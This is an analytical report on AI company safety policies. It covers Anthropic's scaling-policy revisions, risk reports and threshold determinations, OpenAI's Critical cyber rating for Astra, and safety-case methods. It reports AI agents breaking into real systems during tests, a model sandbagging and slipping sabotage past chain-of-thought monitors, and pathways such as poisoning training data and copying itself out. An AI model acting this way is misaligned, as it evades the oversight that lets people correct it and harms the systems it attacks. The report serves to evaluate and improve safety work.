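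Most of the recommendations ask a developer for a "strong argument". At the threshold for novel weapons, for example, the developer should argue that using or stealing the model will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic replaced its lists of controls because it had found that specifying them in advance for future models was too rigid. A developer can meet the new standard in ways nobody has thought of yet, but "strong" and "significantly" are as open to dispute as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". Anthropic concedes this and says that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

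Appendix A of the policy contains commitments that depend on competitors. The two that can force a delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

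The most likely situation falls between the two duties to delay. If a rival is a few months behind and Anthropic cannot tell how good the rival's safeguards are, Anthropic has neither clear evidence of a lead nor strong evidence that the rival is safe, so neither duty applies. The company acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it would decide only after the results are in.

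### Small additions and a large total

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, so its size depends on the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) compares a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Baselines like these stay fixed as the industry advances, but a baseline set by competitors' current models rises with every release.

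Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%, and five firms follow the same rule: a firm may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. If each release adds the full tenth, the first raises the risk to 1.1%, the second to 1.21% and the fifth to about 1.6%. After each firm has released three models, the risk is 1% × 1.1¹⁵, or about 4.2%, more than four times the original level, even though every firm has followed the rule. A fixed ceiling of 2% would have blocked the eighth release.

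The effect is stronger if the firms' models are interchangeable. Suppose all five offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and together they raise the yearly risk from 1% to 3%. An attacker needs only one model, so if one firm withdraws, attackers use the other four and the risk stays at 3%. Each firm can truthfully report that its marginal risk is close to zero, although together the five have added two percentage points.

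These numbers also support Anthropic's argument. If one firm withdraws alone, it gives up its revenue and influence, but the risk stays at 3%. Only a rule that binds all five firms brings it back to 1%. Marginal risk can therefore help one company make a sensible decision, but it doesn't work as a limit on the total risk.

Anthropic has built in some protection against misuse of the marginal risk argument. It promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it judges that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of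 carrying out the policy, normally approve a risk report by themselves. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up by Anthropic to hold it to its public mission, must explicitly approve the report.

How much protection this gives depends on who sits on those bodies and how much power they have. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus for the company's share offering and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The policy also sets no level of total risk at which the Board and the trust must refuse.

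### Other companies' competitor clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Outsiders would at least learn that the standard had changed and why. But the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards would then depend on the rival's. The rival's release would also have already raised the overall risk, so any increase from OpenAI's own change would look smaller by comparison.

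Google DeepMind separated its own commitments from industry-wide recommendations a year before Anthropic did. In its February 2025 framework, it recommended certain safeguards for the industry as a whole and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

Meta's critical threshold covers models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, the threshold might not cover Meta's model if a competitor had already released one that could enable the same scenario. A model that would have stopped development one year could then be permissible the next, even if the policy stayed the same. However, Meta may have meant only a comparison with textbooks and internet searches.

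### Weighing risk against benefit

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's periodic risk reports have had to include a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. A company that ignored benefits would struggle to justify building AI at all, but HSE's objection to relying on utility alone applies here too, because nothing caps the risk. Suppose a company will accept one expected death for every 100 lives it expects a model to save. It may accept 10 deaths if it expects to save 1,000 lives, and 1,000 deaths if it raises its estimate to 100,000 lives, even though the model is no safer.

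Anthropic does not specify an exchange rate like this, and it estimates the benefits of a product it sells, whereas drug regulators weigh the benefits and risks of drugs they do not make. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the benefits it considers include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy, so keeping up with competitors can count in favour of taking a risk. This is consistent with the collective-action argument and would be persuasive if Anthropic really is more careful than the companies that would replace it, but every company in the race can make the same argument about itself.

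### Was the old promise binding?

The early versions also allowed exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and it would press the US government to act. The old policy therefore started from strong safeguards that the company could relax if rivals had weaker ones, whereas the new policy starts from weaker safeguards that the company strengthens if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

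Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, Karnofsky (2026) expected some readers to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also argued that a voluntary policy can be useful without being ironclad, because regulators find it easier to require a practice that companies have already tried.

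In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. One participant said the complaint did not apply to Karnofsky because his comments had been consistent over time. Another disagreed, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

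Karnofsky is right that the text gave Anthropic a way out of its promise to pause, and the critics seem to be right that people understood the promise as binding. Williams and Freund accept both points, and say that Anthropic gave people that impression and failed to correct it. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, worrying that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

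Williams and Freund came to support, on balance, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause after comparing the company's options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exit clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which Williams and Freund thought preferable. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But Williams and Freund add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

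### Redefining the threshold for automated research

AI systems that do AI research could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability, and Anthropic has had a threshold for this since version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

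On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report for the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level. The remaining threshold was roughly the old higher one, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The company also no longer had to write an affirmative case. Anthropic was open about the difficulty, and its regular risk reports cover some of the same material, but it removed a threshold that it was struggling to show its models had not crossed.

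In the new wording, "doubling progress" could mean that AI's overall abilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Version 3.1, in April, specified the first meaning, which is harder to reach because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In the current policy's example, developers normally achieve a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency over some period, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. To double that rate, they must make two periods' worth of gains in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

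Version 3.4, in July, dealt with another case, in which growth in computing power slows enough to halve the pace of AI progress, and AI tools then double it back to where it was. Progress would be twice as fast as it would be without the tools, but no faster than before the slowdown. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing speed. It admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

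A company can now reach the threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress at both twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

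In versions 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to cross. It described the first change as a clarification and explained the second by the threshold's purpose. Its reasons make sense for a threshold about runaway acceleration. The word "expect" makes the threshold easier to cross, because it lets the company act on a forecast before the evidence arrives.

### Reaching the threshold in November 2026

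*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's statements about reaching the threshold in successive versions of its share prospectus. In the original filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended version of 2 November, it said that it had already missed one in this way and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to the news briefing in Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company also warned that it might rewrite the policy. In another amendment, filed on 10 November, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

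One day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. He found no separate announcement of the determination.

Outside reviewers had already found it a very close question whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor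 of 1.97 from the private report's own figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

METR then examined Anthropic's acceleration as of October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its estimate as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Because the range includes values both below and above the threshold of two, measurement alone cannot settle the question, and somebody has to decide how much doubt to tolerate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October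 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, which makes the answer hard for outsiders to check.

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine any heavily redacted risk report on it. At this level, the company also plans to research much stronger security, to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for trouble, and to test its models' alignment. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it achieved this in October, almost three months early. The plan for this threshold does not require the company to stop or slow down. The duties to delay in Appendix A could apply, but only with the evidence about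 competitors described above. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

This is some evidence for the defenders of version 3.0, who had argued that a company would be more willing to admit crossing a threshold if the admission had milder consequences. Nine months later, Anthropic made the admission on the basis of a forecast, without waiting for proof. The tradeoff was that crossing the most serious threshold in its policy required the company to do little that it had not already planned.

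In November, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and others signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Weakened" is a fair description of dropping the promise to pause, but "quietly" is harder to defend for version 3.0, which Anthropic announced and explained in public. The word better fits a determination disclosed only in a share prospectus.

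On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company had stated in version 3.1 that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit, and no rule clearly required this pause. A pause in general release need not affect the use of models inside the company, where they speed up research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants legislation to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also plans to finish a policy framework on the pace of development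 by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

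## System cards and risk reports: from test results to a release decision

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI explained at length how it got from test results to the release decision, so outsiders can more easily find the point where they have to rely on the company's word.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

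The definition of Critical had been public since April 2025. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI began with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra took control of its target much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws. In assessments led by experts, Astra broke into a hardened browser, so that just opening a web page let it run commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several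 flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra was Critical, a classification that brought it extra duties and a delay. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so one browser, one operating system and a set of V8 flaws could have supported an argument either way.

The safeguards are harder to check. OpenAI used the same announcement to set out what a model with Astra's abilities needs and to declare Astra's safeguards sufficient. The safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing new attacks on critical systems. The model must also meet "a very high standard for alignment", and OpenAI must be able to rapidly detect and contain any harmful actions the model takes on its own. Each of these requirements could have a numerical pass mark, but OpenAI published none.

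The announcement reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards. It therefore failed to refuse 8.5%, compared with 41% for Sol. Whether 8.5% is low enough depends partly on how often an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and a request that the model accepts still has to get past separate classifiers and account checks. But the announcement doesn't give a figure for how well all the layers work together, which a limit on residual risk would need.

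OpenAI was also still running a new wave of attacks on its own safeguards when it announced that they were sufficient. It limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company conceded the restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work.

### When the model itself is the attacker

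Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents running a cyber test called ExploitGym had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

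When a model never misbehaves in a test, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. As a rule of thumb, after *n* independent runs without misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). That is about 3% after a hundred runs and 0.3% after a thousand. A model that recognised the test might also behave better in it than elsewhere.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added more evidence in Astra's favour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. But Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring,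 it could deliberately do badly on tests without getting caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors.

OpenAI had named monitoring as its second layer of defence, so its case for release had become stronger on alignment but weaker on monitoring. It justified going ahead on the grounds that the evasions came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Those are sensible reasons, but the company had published no rule for how much loss of monitoring a gain in alignment could offset. Even outsiders who accepted every test result could not tell whether a slightly worse one would have stopped the release.

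OpenAI seems to have some internal pass marks. It described a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model has to go through before internal use, and said it had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face incident. Publishing those marks, at least in outline, would let readers check the verdict without revealing much to an attacker.

### One system card, two ratings

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers a release in two forms. The company made Fable 5 generally available and gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. In the summary, Anthropic writes that its overall assessment for alignment "remains that risk is very low", although general availability creates new ways for harm to arise. Another copy of the card has "low" instead of "very low" in an otherwise identical sentence.

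Anthropic may have edited the card to match its August risk report, in which it raised the same rating. Both versions accompany the same model and release, so whether the release was acceptable evidently didn't depend on which word the card used.

Anthropic reached a similar verdict on automated research, finding the model "well below" its human engineers. It later published scores from a test of how far its models could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic's policy defines its threshold as replacing research staff or doubling the pace of progress, not as a score on this test, so readers can see that Model 2 scored highest but not what score would cross the threshold.

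### The February risk report

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the rewritten policy. It covers four threats, mainly from Claude Opus 4.6, which was the company's most capable model at the time.

| Threat | Main grounds for the rating | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation using it | No sign of dangerous, coherent goals. Monitoring, security controls and alignment audits | "Very low but not negligible" |
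| AI automates research and progress runs away | The model is far from fully automating the work | "Very low" |
| Individuals or small groups obtain known chemical or biological weapons | Filters on conversations, vetting of exempt users, protection against theft | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Better-resourced groups create novel weapons | The model could not yet help such groups | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

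Anthropic attached no probabilities to these ratings in its summary, but it did use a number for severity. Sabotage counts as a priority threat if it could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, which a footnote defines as a proportional increase of 50% or more. A 50% increase would raise a probability from 0.1% to 0.15%, or from 10% to 15%. Without the starting probability, readers can't use the footnote to work out what "very low" means.

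Anthropic gave its verdict on all four threats in two sentences of the summary. It judged the risks low and concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because continuing it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. The body of the report has about four pages on those benefits and less than one on the combined judgment of risk and benefit. Anthropic didn't name a rating that would have failed the test. Novel weapons passed with the highest risk rating and the largest stated uncertainty of the four threats.

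METR (2026), an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for a reviewer to use, but Anthropic could not have had it on release day. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research. The section on automated research is about five pages long, compared with about 45 for sabotage.

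### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic itself later corrected a third February rating, because a safeguard it relied on had not been running everywhere. The company uses classifiers, which are separate filters that scan conversations and block help with biological weapons. Drawing on the August risk report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models from May 2025 until April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries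 about.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

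Tests of a filter measure how well it works on the traffic it checks, but its protection also depends on how much traffic it covers. A filter that stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but covers only 90% of conversations stops about 89% of dangerous requests overall, assuming they are spread evenly. Attackers who know which conversations are not covered will send more of their requests there, which lowers the overall figure. Anthropic wrote in August that its February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

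It seems that a rating could not have stopped anything, and this case is the best available test. With the correct rating, February's table would have shown two threats at "low" instead of one, but Anthropic had already described all four risks as low in its summary when it concluded that they passed.

### The August report's chain of claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most formal part concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, a broader version of the sabotage threat. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), reconstructs the argument. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model that holds back effort on safety research, hides flaws in code to help future misaligned models, poisons their training data, or copies itself to outside computers. It then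 divides misalignment along these pathways into three kinds and treats the risk from each as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Expected harm | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations ("pervasive") | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
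| Unknown, in particular situations only | Chance and harm together: low | | Low |

The three rows add up to the risk from the eight pathways. Anthropic adds the risk from pathways it has not listed and the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model, and argues that both are low. This breakdown is better than a single adjective because a critic can dispute one cell of the table and see how the total changes.

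The rating of "very low" for pervasive misalignment rests on four arguments. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and on tests of the finished models, and "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments with deliberately bad training and on the actual training process. From these it concludes "very unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. These all depend on the first claim in the chain, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if this one did.

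Some invented numbers show how much that matters. Suppose the chance of pervasive misalignment is 1% if models lack covert capabilities and 20% if they have them, because the reassuring evidence then means little. If there is a 10% chance that models have these capabilities, the overall chance of pervasive misalignment is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. More than two-thirds of that comes from the case in which models have covert capabilities, and more tests that assume they don't would hardly reduce that part.

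Mowshowitz accepts most of the conclusions for current models but disputes two steps in the reasoning. Anthropic rates harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, but he argues that its safeguards are likely to have missed any misalignment that is both pervasive and unnoticed. He also doubts that ruling out eight pathways rules out the rest, because Anthropic chose the eight and then designed its defences with them in mind.

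### From "very low" to "low"

Between the two reports, Anthropic published a risk update on Mythos Preview that called the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low". The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Senior people at the company argued on both sides.

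Raising a risk rating because of doubts about one's own argument is good practice, and few companies would publish that they had done it. But Mowshowitz notices that Anthropic had to raise the rating anyway, because it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

The new rating had no automatic consequences. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons to keep Model 2 internal, including its specialised training and its danger, none of which depends on the rating.

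The risk report has no chapter on cyberattacks, the category that includes the incidents that raised the rating. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, notes that the report gives cyberattacks neither a rating nor a threshold. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but finds the omission odd. A reader comparing the cyber risk from Mythos 5 with that from Astra would find a Critical designation from one company and no rating from the other.

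For novel weapons, the wording of the threshold mattered more than the rating. Anthropic reported in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the revised threshold. The same finding might well have met the threshold under its earlier wording.

### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

In 1951, Sherman Kent, who helped to establish intelligence analysis at the CIA, found out how poorly such words convey probability. He and his colleagues had written that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, which surprised the official, who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from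 20% to 80%. He proposed tying each phrase to a range, so that "almost certainly not", for example, would mean 7%, give or take about 5 points.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, assigns probability ranges to terms such as "very unlikely" (below 10%) and "unlikely" (below 33%). David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how readers interpret these terms in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range in the sentence itself.

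The volunteers read "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" as more likely, so their estimates fell closer to 50%. Their estimates also varied widely, partly according to their views on climate change. Having the table available did not solve the problem, but putting the range next to the words helped. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 with samples from 24 countries and in 17 languages.

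Specialists in AI risk may agree more closely than these mostly lay readers did, though Kent's colleagues were specialists and also disagreed. Readers of Anthropic's summary also have no table of definitions to consult. On the IPCC's scale, Anthropic's "very unlikely" would allow an almost 1 in 10 chance of pervasive misalignment, presumably far more than the company means.

The differences grow when readers multiply their estimates together. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as a 30% chance that safeguards fail. The product is 0.3%. Another reader takes the same phrases as 10% and 45%, which gives 4.5%, fifteen times as much. "Low risk" is vaguer than "unlikely" because it combines a probability with a severity without stating either.

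### Who checked the verdicts

Anthropic has let outsiders test some of its reasoning, and the terms have improved. For its review of February's section on automated research, METR saw five redacted passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The review of August's section on misalignment was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. For the section on automated research, METR had extensive private data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report,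 but had not done so as of August.

Anthropic also gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft risk report misrepresented or left out anything. The model found the section on misalignment candid on the whole, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an especially informative incident. Anthropic printed the criticisms and called them fair. As the model pointed out, a Claude model's review of a report on the risks of Claude models is weak evidence of safety, but the objections are useful because humans can follow them up.

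In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that it found a fourth case in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, among transcripts the search had skipped. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The fourth case dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about it a month later, when it rated the model's risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

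Mowshowitz was sceptical of periodic risk reports at first but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic uses them to disclose alarming things it had no obligation to reveal. That candour also shows how loosely the reports' verdicts are tied to release decisions. He says he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to hold back a model that seems dangerous even if it crosses no threshold.

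## Safety cases and the claim that risk is acceptable

A safety case is a structured argument for a conclusion such as "the risk is low". Its writers break the conclusion into smaller claims and give evidence for each, so readers who doubt the conclusion can identify which step they doubt. Anthropic's August 2026 report roughly follows this form. The British nuclear power industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

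### From a top claim to the evidence

The usual definition of a safety case comes from British defence and requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The case must therefore state what people will use the system for and under what conditions. A case for a chatbot behind its developer's filters does not cover a stolen copy of the same model. It also would not have covered the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters were off, a gap that anyone could have found by comparing the stated environment with the real one.

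Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a format called Goal Structuring Notation. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The main claim is at the top of the tree, with the sub-claims below it and an explanation of why they are enough to support it. References to evidence, such as test results or design records, are at the bottom. The explanations matter because data doesn't support a claim by itself. When a model refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests in a test, that is evidence of good protection only if the requests resemble what real attackers would send.

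The top claim in a safety case is usually that the system is "acceptably safe", which means little until somebody says how much risk is acceptable. In the industries that developed safety cases, that standard comes mostly from outside the case itself. The ALARP principle underpins British safety regulation, including in defence and nuclear power, so safety case writers have to show that further safeguards would cost grossly more than they are worth. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. Aircraft designers also work towards the American one-in-a-billion limit.

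Some industries translate the level of acceptable risk into reliability targets for individual safeguards, known as safety integrity levels. Suppose a chemical reactor would overheat dangerously once every 10 years without protection, and the operator will tolerate that once every 10,000 years. The automatic shutdown must then fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Engineers can test whether the system meets that target. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that AI developers could turn their capability and safety levels into similar targets, but notes that they lack the established regulations and standards that other engineers use to set them.

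### The same case with two top claims

Suppose a company plans to offer a model on its own website for a year, with filters on every conversation. Harm H is an attack that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have succeeded without the model. All the figures here are invented. The company could write its case like this:

- The risk of H is low.
  - Few people will try to use the model for such an attack. Evidence: the company's records of banned accounts.
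  - The filters stop most of those who try. Evidence: the company hired 500 people to attack the filters for a week each, and 4 got through.
  - People who get through gain little. Evidence: in a laboratory trial, novices did only slightly better with the model than with a search engine.

Or it could use much the same evidence for a more definite claim:

- The probability of H during the year is below 1 in 1,000.
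  - No more than 20 people will seriously try. Evidence: the records of banned accounts, and estimates from the police and intelligence agencies.
  - No more than 1 in 50 of them will get through the filters. Evidence: the 4 successes among 500 hired attackers, which put the true rate below 1 in 50 with about 95% confidence.
  - No more than 1 in 1,000 of those who get through will carry out H because of the model. Evidence: the laboratory trial and experts' estimates.

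Multiplying the three bounds gives 20 × 1/50 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 2,500, so the model is within the limit.

Suppose the company hires better attackers and 50 of the 500 get through. The second case fails, because 20 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 is 1 in 500, twice the limit. The company has to improve the filters, restrict the model or find stronger evidence elsewhere in the tree. The first case still holds as worded, since filters that stop 90% of attackers still stop "most" of them. If the police find 100 serious attempts a year instead of 20, the second case fails again, but the first still holds because 100 people are "few" on a website with millions of users.

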